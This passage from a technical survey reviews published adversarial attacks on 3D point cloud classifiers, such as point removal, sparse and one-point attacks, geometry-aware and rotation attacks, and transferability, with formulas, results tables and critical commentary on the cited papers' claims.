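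The attack removes the five points with the highest scores, computes new scores for the remaining points and repeats. It recomputes the scores because a point can become more important once its neighbours are gone. The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40 after each method removes points from clouds of 1,024. The random baseline removes up to 200 points, and the other two methods remove exactly 200.

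| Network | Random points | Points that supply the most pooled features | Points with the highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87–89% | 58.1% | 44.3% |
| PointNet++ | 88–90% | not applicable | 58.5% |
| DGCNN | 89–91% | not applicable | 64.2% |

Choosing points by the number of features they supply does worse, probably because this number doesn't reflect how much the rest of the network relies on those features for the label. The gradient reflects both. Removing the points with the lowest scores instead raised accuracy to about 91% on all three networks, so some points had been causing misclassifications.

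Some of the new labels in this experiment may not be mistakes. The removed points often form a whole part, such as the base of a lamp, and Zheng and colleagues note that people also recognise some of the remaining clouds as different objects. The drop in accuracy therefore partly reflects real changes to the shape. Naderi and Bajić describe a removal attack that selects points by combining fourteen features of the cloud, without using the target classifier.

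### Limiting the number of points

Removing 200 points is a fifth of the cloud. Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, try to change as few as possible. They give each point a switch $a_i$, equal to 1 if the attack may move the point and 0 otherwise, and include the number of open switches in the objective:

$$\min\;\lambda_1\sum_i a_i+\lambda_2 D(P,P')+h(P')$$

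The last term is an untargeted margin loss, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. Finding the exact best set of switches is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. The search therefore lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1, and at the end every switch above zero counts as open. The same objective works for adding points if the attacker copies some points and gives switches only to the copies. By moving about 4% of the points, the attack fooled PointNet more than 89% of the time on ModelNet40 and more than 90% of the time on scans of real indoor objects.

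This approach penalises the number of points but lets the attack use more if that helps it succeed. *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (Arya, Naderi and Kasaei, 2021) sets hard limits instead. The attacker may add at most n points, and each must stay within a distance ε of an original point. Neighbouring points in these clouds are about 0.05 apart. The paper's untargeted attack copies the n points with the largest gradients and moves the copies using PGD. The steps start large so the copies can travel over the surface, then shrink as the search goes on.

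| Limit | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points within 0.05 | 36.5% | 21.0% | 12.6% |
| 100 points within 0.05 | 77.6% | 52.5% | 29.3% |
| 25 points within 0.1 | 88.5% | 56.5% | 28.7% |
| 100 points within 0.1 | 99.5% | 97.0% | 60.0% |

On PointNet and PointNet++, doubling the distance that points could move helped the attack more than quadrupling the number of points, so the number of changed points means little without that distance. The search method also matters. With 100 points allowed to move within 0.05, using a constant step size lowered the success rate against PointNet from 77.6% to 67.0%.

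*Shape Prior Guided Attack* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2022) changes at most 5% of the points. It divides the space around the object into small blocks and penalises changes block by block, which leaves most blocks untouched. In tests on ModelNet40, with 2,048 points per cloud, classification failed at about 90 changed points.

### Moving a single point

The extreme case, a one-point attack, came from an attempt to maximise confidence with no limit on distance. In *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, Tan and Kotthaus (2021) raised a label's logit for 1,000 steps to see what PointNet treats as a typical example of that label. The resulting point cloud did not look like a recognisable object. A few points had moved far outwards, and these accounted for almost all of the effect on the logit.

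Their attack exploits this by moving one point. It chooses the point with Integrated Gradients, which explains a network's output by adding up gradients along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one. This can identify important points even when their gradients at the actual input may be close to zero. The attack moves the point to lower the correct label's logit, and adds random noise to its position whenever progress stops.

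This untargeted attack succeeded on 98.7% of objects with PointNet, 99.1% with PointNet++ and 90.9% with DGCNN. Removing the noise lowered the rate on PointNet to 56.1%, and using ordinary gradients to choose the point lowered it to 82.5%.

These rates are much less alarming given how far the point ended up from the object. Each coordinate of the original clouds lies between −1 and 1, but the average Hausdorff distance was about 0.85 on PointNet, 1.7 on DGCNN and 16 on PointNet++. On PointNet++, the point was, on average, several times the object's length away from it. A simple outlier filter flagged 98.6% of the altered clouds. Tan and Kotthaus present the attack mainly as a tool for studying networks.

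Attacks that use one point are much less effective when the attacker wants a particular label. On PointNet, the attack succeeded 58.5% of the time when the target was the second-highest-scoring label, 20.9% for a random target and 6.3% for the lowest-scoring label. A variant that uses more points until it succeeds reached a random target 97.7% of the time, with an average of ten points.

Tan and Kotthaus tried the same idea on images of handwritten digits, where changing one pixel worked only 1.2% of the time. When they let the pixel take values outside the normal greyscale range, the rate rose to 51.7%. Much of PointNet's weakness to single points thus comes from having no limit on coordinates. Max pooling also contributes, since one extreme point can set many features at once. Replacing it with average pooling cut the attack's success rate from 98.7% to 44.8%, while accuracy on clean clouds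 fell from 87.1% to 83.8%. Median pooling, which ignores extreme values, cut the success rate to 0.9% but reduced accuracy to 74.5%.

### Displacement and contribution

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Local Aggressive Adversarial Attacks on 3D Point Cloud*, examined how much of the movement in an ordinary attack is useful. After an attack that could move every point, they compared each point's displacement with its contribution, defined as the confidence the network regains when the point returns to its original position. They sorted the points into ten groups by displacement, on a scale from 0 to 1. More than 46% of the points had displacements between 0.1 and 0.3. These points accounted for about a third of the total displacement but only 14% of the contribution. The points that moved furthest, between 0.6 and 1, accounted for about 3% of the contribution.

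The L3A attack concentrates on points with large gradients and their neighbours. During the search, it also moves unimportant points back towards their original positions, which frees some of the budget for other points. It still selects 25% to 40% of the points, so it is sparse only compared with attacks on the whole cloud.

Sun and colleagues also object to what they call multi-label optimisation. An untargeted attack that lowers confidence in the right label can raise confidence in all the wrong labels at once. They argue that the wrong labels then compete, which makes the search unstable, and that it is better to promote only the wrong label with the highest confidence.

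This objection does not apply to targeted attacks, or to the untargeted margin loss, which raises only the strongest rival at each step. It is also weaker than it looks for the loss that Sun and colleagues use as their baseline, the right label's probability $p_y$. For a wrong label j,

$$\frac{\partial p_y}{\partial z_j}=-p_y\,p_j$$

so an attack that lowers $p_y$ pushes each wrong logit up in proportion to that label's probability. In the earlier bottle example, with confidences of 11.4% for "vase" and 4.2% for "chair", "vase" gets 2.7 times the push of "chair". The leading rival has an advantage from the start.

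To test their idea, Sun and colleagues added two terms to the baseline. The score loss rewards a higher probability for the leading wrong label. The contractive loss asks that label to beat the right one by a margin, and also raises its probability relative to the other wrong labels. They reported these success rates:

| Version | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, all points | 98.3% | 96.1% | 100% |
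| With score loss | 98.8% | 97.2% | 100% |
| With contractive loss | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Baseline, selected points only | 97.2% | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| Complete L3A | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

The score loss is the most direct test, and it gained only 0.5 and 1.1 percentage points on the first two networks. DGCNN had no room for improvement. The contractive loss gained more, but it changes more than the number of labels that the attack promotes. It includes the ratio of one wrong label's probability to those of the others. The softmax denominator cancels in this ratio, so its gradient remains useful even when the network gives the right label a probability near 1, where the baseline's gradient nearly vanishes. The stronger gradient could therefore explain the improvement even if competition between labels does no harm. Sun and colleagues also plot the search for three objects. Two of these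 searches converged poorly until the new losses were added, but three examples are too few to establish the cause. Their results support a small benefit from favouring one wrong label, but do not prove the proposed reason for it.

Selecting points made the attack less successful on all three networks (fourth row), so the points that L3A leaves out were of some use. Sun and colleagues accept this because a cloud looks more like the original when most of its points stay in place.

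### Choosing points that work together

Returning one point at a time to its original position cannot show what several points achieve together. Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, try to find groups of points whose combined movement is especially effective. Their attack, SCP, starts with the 256 points that have the largest gradients. It builds a group from them one point at a time, keeping a point if the loss L remains convex, or curved upwards, as the group moves. For two points with movements $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, convexity means that

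$$L\big(\tfrac12\delta_1+\tfrac12\delta_2\big)<\tfrac12L(\delta_1)+\tfrac12L(\delta_2)$$

Moving both points halfway then gives a lower loss than the average of the losses from moving each point alone the full distance. Tang and colleagues print the inequality with the opposite sign, but convexity implies the version given here, which also favours an attacker who minimises L.

However, convexity is a doubtful sign of cooperation. The function $a^2+b^2$ is convex even though $a$ and $b$ do not affect each other, so points that act independently can pass the test. Tang and colleagues also do not compare their groups with the same number of points chosen by gradient alone, which would show how much the convexity test adds.

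The attack is effective. The table compares it with Kim and colleagues' method in untargeted tests on ModelNet40. Point Transformer uses attention to combine information from neighbouring points, and Mamba3D is a newer network that processes the point cloud as a sequence.

| Network | Kim and colleagues | SCP |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.4% with 36 points | 100% with 34 points |
| DGCNN | 73.6% with 138 points | 100% with 62 points |
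| Point Transformer | 54.7% with 207 points | 100% with 52 points |
| Mamba3D | 73.3% with 74 points | 100% with 49 points |

SCP's longer search may explain part of the gap. It runs ten rounds of 500 steps, while Kim and colleagues used 250 steps in their own experiments. SubAttack, the other 2025 method that concentrates on subsets, is less strict about sparsity because Chen and colleagues also let it move the whole cloud.

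SCP still fooled PointNet 87.8% of the time when limited to two points, and 98.0% when limited to five. The average L2 change was 0.45 with two points and 0.52 with about thirty, so the larger group mostly spread a similar amount of movement over more points. If two points share a change of 0.45 equally, each moves about 0.32. Tang and colleagues do not test the one-point attack, which succeeded more often on PointNet but moved its point by about 0.85.

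## How do attackers keep the change from being noticed?

Stray points are often the most visible sign of an attack, and an attack that only maximises the target-label score tends to create them. In PointNet, many points have a gradient of zero, so the attack moves only the others. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, observed that a weakly constrained attack moves a small group of points much too far instead of moving all of them a little. The adversarial loss contains no information about the object's surface, so the changes that most improve the score may move points off that surface.

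A change can be noticeable even if its L2 or Chamfer value is small. For a tabletop of 1,024 points, L2 and squared Chamfer are the same whether one point rises by 0.3, about six times the usual gap between neighbours, or every point rises by 0.009. Both measures also ignore direction, so a point that slides 0.02 along the tabletop counts the same as one that rises 0.02 above it.

Wen and colleagues argue that these outliers matter more in point clouds than small errors do in images. Texture and shading hide noise in a photograph. A point cloud has neither, so people judge its shape mostly from depth and outline, where a stray point looks like a spike. They cite research into how people recognise shapes from outlines, and a study in which gallery visitors preferred gentle curves to sharp points. The gallery study is weak support, since preferring a curve is different from noticing a displaced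 point.

### Matching the original curvature

Wen and colleagues' attack, GeoA3, penalises three kinds of geometric change:

$$\min_{S'}\;f_{\text{CE}}(S')+\beta\big(D_C+0.1\,D_H+D_{\text{curv}}\big)$$

Here $D_C$ is the Chamfer distance in both directions and $D_H$ is the one-way Hausdorff distance. The last term compares the curvature around each altered point with the curvature around the nearest original point. For a point p with k nearest neighbours q, the attack approximates curvature as

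$$\kappa(p)=\frac1k\sum_{q}\left|\left\langle\frac{q-p}{\lVert q-p\rVert},\,n_p\right\rangle\right|$$

where $n_p$ is the normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface. The attack estimates it as the direction in which the neighbours spread out least. On a flat surface every neighbour lies at a right angle to the normal, so κ is zero. For the altered point p′, the attack uses its new neighbours but keeps the normal from the original cloud, and the penalty is the average of $(\kappa'(p')-\kappa(p))^2$ over all altered points.

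If a point on a flat tabletop has all its neighbours 0.05 away and rises by 0.05, its κ jumps from 0 to 0.71. If the neighbours rise with it, κ stays at 0. The term therefore permits a smooth bulge, and the two distances have to limit its height. A sharp edge in the original object adds no penalty as long as it stays equally sharp.

Wen and colleagues replaced the margin loss with cross-entropy as the adversarial loss, which continues to raise confidence in the target after the label has changed. They then ran targeted attacks on PointNet, removing or replacing one part of the method at a time. Every version succeeded 100% of the time, so the versions differed only in how rough the result was and how often the attack still worked after a filter had deleted likely outliers. Roughness was measured as the average distance of a point's neighbours from a fitted plane, taken where that average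 was largest in the cloud.

| Version | Success after losing 1% of points | Success after losing 10% | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoA3 | 83.5% | 31.6% | 0.097 |
| Without Chamfer | 82.2% | 30.2% | 0.102 |
| Without Hausdorff | 24.5% | 6.6% | 0.159 |
| Without curvature | 53.9% | 5.6% | 0.106 |
| With margin loss | 78.6% | 21.2% | 0.082 |
| Xiang and colleagues | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.177 |
| Xiang and colleagues, with cross-entropy | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.196 |

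The Hausdorff term is the most effective at preventing outliers. The curvature term becomes slightly more important when the filter removes 10% of the points, probably because it spreads the change more evenly. The Chamfer term contributes little. Cross-entropy makes the attack harder to filter out but roughens the surface. It barely helps Xiang and colleagues' attack, which lacks the geometric terms. The roughness measure is based on the same idea as the curvature term, so it is not a neutral way to compare GeoA3 with other attacks.

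### Sliding points along the surface

A penalty only discourages points from leaving the surface. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, instead removed the direction that leads off it. Their attack gives each point its own coordinate system, in which two axes lie in the plane that touches the surface there (the tangent plane) and the third follows the normal n:

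$$p'=R\,\big(p-(p\cdot n)\,n\big)$$

The subtraction shifts the origin onto the tangent plane, and the rotation R lines up the axes, so the point's third coordinate becomes zero. (Huang and colleagues print a plus sign, but only a minus gives zero.) The attack then repeats these steps 50 times:

1. Compute the gradient $(g_1,g_2,g_3)$ of an untargeted margin loss in the new coordinates.
2. Set $g_3$ to zero and take a small step downhill along the other two axes.
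3. Convert the points back to ordinary coordinates and undo any movement beyond 0.16 on an axis.
4. Estimate new tangent planes from the altered cloud.

If a point on a horizontal tabletop has the gradient (3, 4, 12), an ordinary attack would move it almost vertically. The shape-invariant attack discards the vertical component, 12, and moves the point along the tabletop in the direction opposite to (3, 4, 0). The length of the remaining gradient, 5 instead of 13, measures how much the loss can change per unit of movement along the surface.

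| Attack | PointNet success | Chamfer | Hausdorff | DGCNN success | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 0.00070 | 0.031 | 99.4% | 0.00168 | 0.024 |
| Xiang and colleagues | 99.9% | 0.00033 | 0.021 | 100% | 0.00101 | 0.025 |
| Shape-invariant | 99.8% | 0.00022 | 0.020 | 99.9% | 0.00063 | 0.013 |

The new attack succeeds as often as the others with less distortion, although on PointNet its Hausdorff distance is only slightly lower than that of Xiang and colleagues' attack. Keeping points on tangent planes is a looser restriction than keeping them on the exact surface, as Liu and colleagues did, because a straight step along the plane leaves a curved surface. A step of 0.05 around the side of a cylinder ends 0.0025 above the surface if the radius is 0.5, and 0.021 above it if the radius is 0.05.

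Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that normals are hard to estimate at edges and corners. They suggest using more, smaller steps, which takes longer. The change of coordinates may also matter less in other attacks. *Eidos* (2024) tested it as an addition to its own method and found that it helped little.

### Curvature and symmetry

*Rethinking Perturbation Directions for Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds* (2023) found that movements along the normal and the tangent plane differ in their sensitivity to curvature, and combined the two. In *Curvature-Invariant Adversarial Attacks for 3D Point Clouds*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2024) also distinguished between directions within the tangent plane. A point on a cylinder can slide along the cylinder's length without changing the shape, but a step around the side takes it off the surface. Their attack therefore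 lets each point move only towards the inside of the object and along one direction in the tangent plane, chosen to favour the flatter direction.

The four untargeted attacks tested all had the same limit of 0.16 per coordinate. The last column for each network gives the change in Gaussian curvature, the product of the curvatures in the most and least curved directions.

| Attack | PointNet success | Hausdorff | Curvature change | DGCNN success | Hausdorff | Curvature change |
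|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 90.6% | 0.041 | 0.00069 | 95.8% | 0.041 | 0.00150 |
| GeoA3 | 92.5% | 0.035 | 0.00054 | 95.7% | 0.031 | 0.00085 |
| Shape-invariant | 94.2% | 0.035 | 0.00045 | 96.3% | 0.031 | 0.00080 |
| Curvature-invariant | 96.3% | 0.033 | 0.00042 | 96.5% | 0.030 | 0.00070 |

The new attack leads in every column, but by small margins, and the tests used only five iterations. GeoA3's own tests used 500 steps per round, so this comparison favours methods that work quickly.

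The explanation for the gain is also doubtful. The attack takes its two curvatures from the spread of a point's neighbours, which is a different quantity from curvature. On an evenly sampled cylinder, the neighbours spread slightly further along the length than around the side, so the method would mistake the flat direction for the curved one. When Zhang, Gu and colleagues tested the two rules separately on PointNet, restricting movement in the tangent plane cut the curvature change from 0.00053 to 0.00042, while the inward rule alone had no benefit. The gain could come from giving each point less freedom to move, regardless of which direction it can still move in.

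*SymAttack* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the object's symmetry as a guide. Symmetry links distant parts of the object, while curvature describes only a point's immediate surroundings. A smooth, shallow dent in one wing of an airplane may still stand out because the other wing doesn't have it.

### Rotating the whole object

All these methods assume that a small distance from the original means a small change to the object. In *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) used isometries to change the predicted labels. Isometries are transformations, such as rotations and reflections, that preserve the distance between every pair of points. The matrix $A$ of an isometry that keeps the centre fixed satisfies $A^{\mathsf T}A=I$.

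One black-box attack divides the possible rotations about the three axes into 64 boxes and keeps a running estimate of the success rate in each. For every attempt, it draws a random value from each estimate, picks the box with the highest value, tries a random rotation from that box and updates the estimate. This procedure, Thompson sampling, favours boxes that have worked before but still explores the others. Within ten attempts per object, the attack fooled PointNet 98.3% of the time, PointNet++ 95.7% and DGCNN 97.3%. A single attempt fooled PointNet 92.7% of the time.

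Such a high success rate for a single attempt suggests that the networks had not learned to recognise tilted objects. Zhao and colleagues had trained them with random rotations about only one axis. When they trained PointNet on clouds rotated about all three axes, the attack succeeded less often, but average accuracy on ordinary clouds fell to 69.5%. Rotating only 10% to 30% of the training clouds kept accuracy around 90%, but the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time.

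Rotating an object preserves its shape but produces a very large change by the usual measures. If 1,024 points lie 0.5 from the axis, a 45° rotation gives an L2 distance of about 12, about forty times the average in Xiang and colleagues' attack. A viewer might notice that a chair is lying on its side but would still call it a chair. L2 distance therefore doesn't measure whether people notice a change or whether they still recognise the object, and these two things can differ. *Cage-Based Deformation* makes a similar distinction between attacks that keep a cloud almost identical to the original and attacks that deform it in a way that looks natural.

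Zhao and colleagues' white-box attack also stretches or squeezes the object a little. It minimises a margin loss together with the largest singular value of $A^{\mathsf T}A-I$. This penalty is zero for a pure rotation and otherwise equals the greatest relative change in any squared length. With unrestricted rotation angles, the attack succeeded at least 98.1% of the time on four networks. The penalty never exceeded 0.068, which corresponds to lengthening the object by about 3%. Limiting the rotation to smaller angles required much more stretching, as these results for PointNet show.

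| Limit on each angle | Rotation alone | Rotation and stretching | Average penalty when stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.20 |
| 11.25° | 69.5% | 99.8% | 0.14 |
| 5.6° | 18.0% | 98.2% | 0.25 |
| 2.8° | 5.5% | 95.5% | 0.36 |

Zhao and colleagues report in their abstract a success rate above 95% within an "imperceptible rotation range" of 2.81°. Rotation alone achieves only 5.5% in that range. The rest depends on changing the object's shape, which can be easy to see. A penalty of 0.36 means making the object up to 16% longer or 20% shorter in some direction, and the largest penalty, 2.6, means nearly doubling its length.

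### Changing the topology

*Topo-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to alter a cloud's topology, meaning its separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. Isolated points have no loops or cavities, so the attack uses persistent homology, which detects them at every scale. The method places a ball around each point and grows all the balls at the same rate. Pieces merge when balls touch, and a loop appears when a ring of balls closes and disappears when the balls fill the hole. A persistence diagram records the radius at which each feature appears (its birth) and disappears (its death). Long-lived features usually reflect the object's overall form, while short-lived ones are often noise.

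Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 give a simple diagram. As a ball grows around each point, the four pieces present at radius 0 merge into one at radius 0.5, when a loop also appears. The loop disappears at 0.71, when the balls reach the centre, so its lifetime is 0.21. If an attacker moves two corners to make a 1 by 1.2 rectangle, the loop appears at 0.6 and disappears at 0.78. There is still exactly one loop, but its lifetime falls to 0.18.

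Topo-ADV uses PGD to minimise the sum of an untargeted margin loss, a topological loss and a geometric penalty. One part of the topological loss adds up the 50 longest lifetimes for each kind of feature. The attack first shortens these lifetimes to weaken the existing structure, then lengthens them to create new structure. The other part uses a small neural network to convert each diagram into a list of numbers. It is meant to push the altered cloud's list away from the original's, but minimising it as printed would pull the two lists together. The geometric penalty covers Chamfer distance, normals, curvature and smoothness. After each step, the attack also removes movement along the original normals, much as the shape-invariant attack does.

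Nampoothiry and colleagues compare Topo-ADV with ten earlier attacks, including those below. The curvature score measures the change in how much curvature varies across the cloud, and the uniformity score reflects how unevenly the points are spaced. Lower is better for both. HiT-ADV, from *Hide in Thicket* (2024), hides its changes in parts of the surface that are already complex.

| Attack | PointNet success | Curvature | Uniformity | DGCNN success | Curvature | Uniformity |
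|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 100% | 0.95 | 0.297 | 100% | 1.02 | 0.292 |
| GeoA3 | 100% | 1.71 | 0.292 | 99.7% | 1.03 | 0.289 |
| Shape-invariant | 99.3% | 1.46 | 0.306 | 96.1% | 2.32 | 0.556 |
| HiT-ADV | 100% | 0.47 | 0.288 | 100% | 0.19 | 0.287 |
| Topo-ADV | 99.9% | 1.23 | 0.012 | 100% | 2.85 | 0.014 |

Topo-ADV's uniformity score is more than twenty times better than any other attack's. That gap is hard to interpret, because the ten earlier attacks all score between 0.28 and 0.39 on PointNet despite working very differently, and there is no baseline score for unaltered clouds. On DGCNN, Topo-ADV's curvature score is the second worst of the eleven attacks. Its Hausdorff distance on ModelNet40 is 0.23, several times the usual gap between neighbouring points, which is hard to reconcile with describing the altered clouds as "geometrically indistinguishable" from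 the originals.

The experiments don't show that changes in topology cause the misclassification. The attack on PointNet succeeded 99.2% of the time with the margin loss alone and 99.1% with the topological loss added. The topological loss also has a weight of only 0.001, compared with 10 for the margin loss. The diagrams did change, mostly for cavities, but Nampoothiry and colleagues count any difference in a summary of the lifetimes as a change in topology. By that standard, stretching the square into a rectangle would also count in most clouds. They don't report how much the other attacks, or the margin loss alone, change the diagrams.

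### Do the measures match what people see?

Naderi and Bajić describe adversarial attacks as imperceptible to the human eye. Of the attacks above with published results in this section, only GeoA3 has been tested with people. Wen and colleagues recruited 128 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them pictures of an original point cloud and two altered versions, one from GeoA3 and one from Xiang and colleagues' attack. In 82.1% of 1,500 trials, participants judged the GeoA3 version closer to the original.

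This is good evidence that GeoA3's changes are less conspicuous, but it doesn't show that they are unnoticeable. Participants had to choose one of two altered clouds, so GeoA3 could have done better in every trial even if everyone saw its changes. They also looked at still pictures, in which a stray point may be hidden.

The test does offer a rough check on the geometric measures, since several papers score the same two attacks on PointNet:

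| Measure | Xiang and colleagues | GeoA3 | Same preference as people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughness | 0.177 | 0.097 | Yes |
| Hausdorff | 0.041 | 0.035 | Yes |
| Change in Gaussian curvature | 0.00069 | 0.00054 | Yes |
| Uniformity score | 0.297 | 0.292 | Yes, barely |
| Curvature score in *Topo-ADV* | 0.95 | 1.71 | No |

The curvature score ranks the two attacks in the opposite order from the participants, although the experiments used different settings and one pair of attacks is too few to validate a measure. HiT-ADV raises a similar doubt about the score. It scores best on curvature in Nampoothiry and colleagues' comparison, but Chen and colleagues looked at its output and found the deformations visible, despite few outliers. They were judging a rival method themselves, without a panel of viewers.

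Researchers also disagree about what people notice. Nampoothiry and colleagues assume that viewers are sensitive to uneven spacing. *EIA* (2025) concentrates its changes at edges, assuming that people tolerate them better there than on flat areas. Naderi and Bajić suggest that changes to point clouds may be less obvious than changes to images because people are less familiar with point clouds, but Wen and colleagues argue the opposite.

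For most of these attacks, "imperceptible" means only that the altered cloud scored well on measures the researchers chose. A direct test would show people one cloud at a time, half of them unaltered, and ask whether each was altered. If the changes were imperceptible, people would be right about half the time. Asking people to name each object as well would show whether the original label still fits, which matters most for attacks that rotate or deform the whole object.

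## Does an attack built on one network fool another?

Nearly all the attacks so far use the gradients of the network they are meant to fool. An attacker without those gradients can build clouds on a surrogate network and rely on transfer, meaning that the clouds also fool a different network. Xiang and colleagues tested transfer by giving the clouds they had built on PointNet to PointNet++, DGCNN, a PointNet trained with data augmentation, and a PointNet trained from different random initial weights.

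The other networks hardly ever predicted the attacker's target label, so the table counts any wrong label as a success. The attacks penalised the size of the change to the point cloud but set no fixed limit on it.

| Attack built on PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | Augmented PointNet | PointNet, other initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving points | 3.9% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Adding points, Hausdorff penalty | 8.9% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
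| Adding points, Chamfer penalty | 3.6% | 7.4% | 5.7% | 7.8% |
| Adding three clusters | 8.9% | 16.9% | 46.5% | 48.3% |
| Adding three airplanes | 9.6% | 16.5% | 34.5% | 39.2% |

Moving points had reached the target label every time on the original PointNet.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

When an attack fails to fool a second network, the usual explanation is that it overfits to the first. A network in training can pick up patterns that hold only in its training data. Similarly, an attack that raises one network's confidence in a wrong label follows that network's gradients, including those that arise from accidents of its weights. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, 2025) draws the same parallel between how well a model generalises and how well an attack transfers.

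The first row of the table fits this explanation well, because even a PointNet with the same design was fooled only 5.5% of the time. The clusters fit it less well, because they fooled other PointNets about half of the time. They fooled PointNet++ and DGCNN much less often, so they must exploit something that PointNets have in common. An attack can apparently overfit to a type of network as well as to one set of weights.

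Another, simpler explanation for the first row is that Xiang and colleagues' clouds only just get the wrong label. In the earlier four-point example, moving two points by 0.6 gave "tall" a score of 2.6 against 2.4 for "wide". A second network that adds 0.5 to every score for "wide" would still correctly choose "wide", by 2.9 to 2.6. Moving the points by 0.8 would fool both networks.

In *AdvPC*, Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues (2019) reran the attack with larger limits on movement, letting each coordinate change by up to 0.18 or 0.45, and used a loss with a margin of 30 logits. Both limits are generous, since even 0.18 is more than three times the usual gap between neighbouring points, and a point can move that far along all three axes at once.

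With a budget of 0.18, the clouds built on PointNet fooled PointNet++ 10.4% of the time and DGCNN 6.8%. But these networks already mislabelled 8.5% and 6.3% of the unaltered clouds, so the attack added only 1.9 and 0.5 percentage points. Raising the budget to 0.45 didn't make the attack transfer better. This counts against the simpler explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the search could still keep a cloud whose lead was well below 30.

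### Surviving reconstruction

AdvPC, Hamdi and colleagues' own attack, adds an autoencoder. This is a network that compresses a cloud into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the cloud from that list. Since it has learned from ordinary objects, it tends to remove unusual changes. The attack has to fool the surrogate F both before and after the autoencoder G rebuilds the cloud:

$$\min_{S'}\;(1-\gamma)\,f\big(F(S')\big)+\gamma\,f\big(F(G(S'))\big)$$

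Both terms use the margin loss, with γ set to 0.25. A change that works only because of a quirk in F will probably be lost in the rebuilding, so the second term favours changes to the shape itself.

With a budget of 0.18, AdvPC clouds built on PointNet fooled PointNet++ 27.6% of the time and DGCNN 22.4%. Clouds built on DGCNN fooled PointNet++ 64.4% of the time but PointNet only 19.6%. Averaged over all pairs of networks and budgets up to 0.75, AdvPC's transfer rate was 24.9%, compared with 11.5% for Xiang and colleagues' attack. These figures all include mistakes the networks make without an attack. Adding the second term lowered success on DGCNN itself from 100% to 94.8%.

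When the autoencoder rebuilt a point cloud of a toilet that had been attacked with AdvPC, the result looked like a chair. Hamdi and colleagues saw this drift towards similar classes only with AdvPC. This suggests that AdvPC moves the object towards another real shape, which would help the attack fool other networks but also makes the original label less certain.

### Changing the coarse shape

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting 3D Adversarial Attacks with Attacking On Frequency*, restrict the search to broad, smooth changes. Their attack, AOF, links each point to its nearest neighbours and gives closer pairs a larger weight w. For a change that moves point i by $x_i$ along one axis, the roughness is

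$$\sum_{i,j\text{ linked}} w_{ij}\,(x_i-x_j)^2$$

Suppose four points in a row are joined by links of weight 1. Raising all four by 0.1 has a roughness of 0, while moving them alternately up and down by 0.1 has a roughness of 0.12. Any change to a cloud of 1,024 points is a mixture of 1,024 basic patterns, the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian matrix. The attack can sort these from smooth to rough, and AOF optimises only the 100 smoothest. Its loss also requires the cloud to fool the surrogate when only the smooth patterns remain, much as AdvPC requires the cloud to fool it after reconstruction.

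The idea depends on different networks relying on the same coarse shape. To check this, Liu, Zhang and colleagues kept only the 100 smoothest patterns of each training cloud. PointNet still labelled 96.5% of these reduced clouds correctly, PointNet++ 89.4% and DGCNN 88.5%, compared with nearly 100% for the full clouds. These networks therefore rely mostly on coarse shape. The attack transferred least often when it could use all 1,024 patterns.

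They also improved the measurement by counting only clouds that the network labels correctly before the attack. For Xiang and colleagues' attack, built on PointNet and tested on DGCNN, this cut the apparent success rate from 12.2% to 4.2%. By the stricter count, AOF clouds built on PointNet with a budget of 0.18 fooled PointNet++ 57.2% of the time and DGCNN 29.4%. For AdvPC, the rates were 30.4% and 14.8%. A budget of 0.45 gave nearly the same results.

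PointNet was again the hardest network to fool with attacks built on another network, perhaps because it is the only one that ignores neighbouring points before pooling. AOF clouds built on PointNet++ fooled it only 7.9% of the time, and those built on DGCNN did so 14.0% of the time.

### Making parts of the change work alone

He, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced PF-Attack in *Generating Transferable 3D Adversarial Point Cloud via Random Perturbation Factorization*. They took successful GeoA3 attacks on PointNet and randomly split each change in two, assigning each coordinate's movement to one part or the other. Either part alone still fooled PointNet about 84% of the time with a budget of 0.18, and about 92% with 0.45.

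At every step, PF-Attack randomly splits its change to the point cloud into two parts and optimises the whole change and both parts together. If one part alone is enough to cause the wrong label, the whole change should move the cloud well past the boundary between the correct and wrong labels, where a network with a slightly different boundary would also misclassify it.

The printed formula doesn't match this reasoning. It minimises the squared gap between the correct label's probability and the most probable wrong label's, which would move the point cloud towards the decision boundary. Either the formula has the wrong sign or the attack works for some other reason.

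With a budget of 0.18, clouds that the attack built on PointNet fooled PointNet++ 61.5% of the time and DGCNN 24.8%. These rates include mistakes the networks would have made without an attack. The gain over AdvPC was large on PointNet++ but small on DGCNN. When the surrogate was the multi-scale version of PointNet++, AdvPC did better against DGCNN, fooling it 39.6% of the time compared with 24.3% for this attack.

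### Attacking features that networks share

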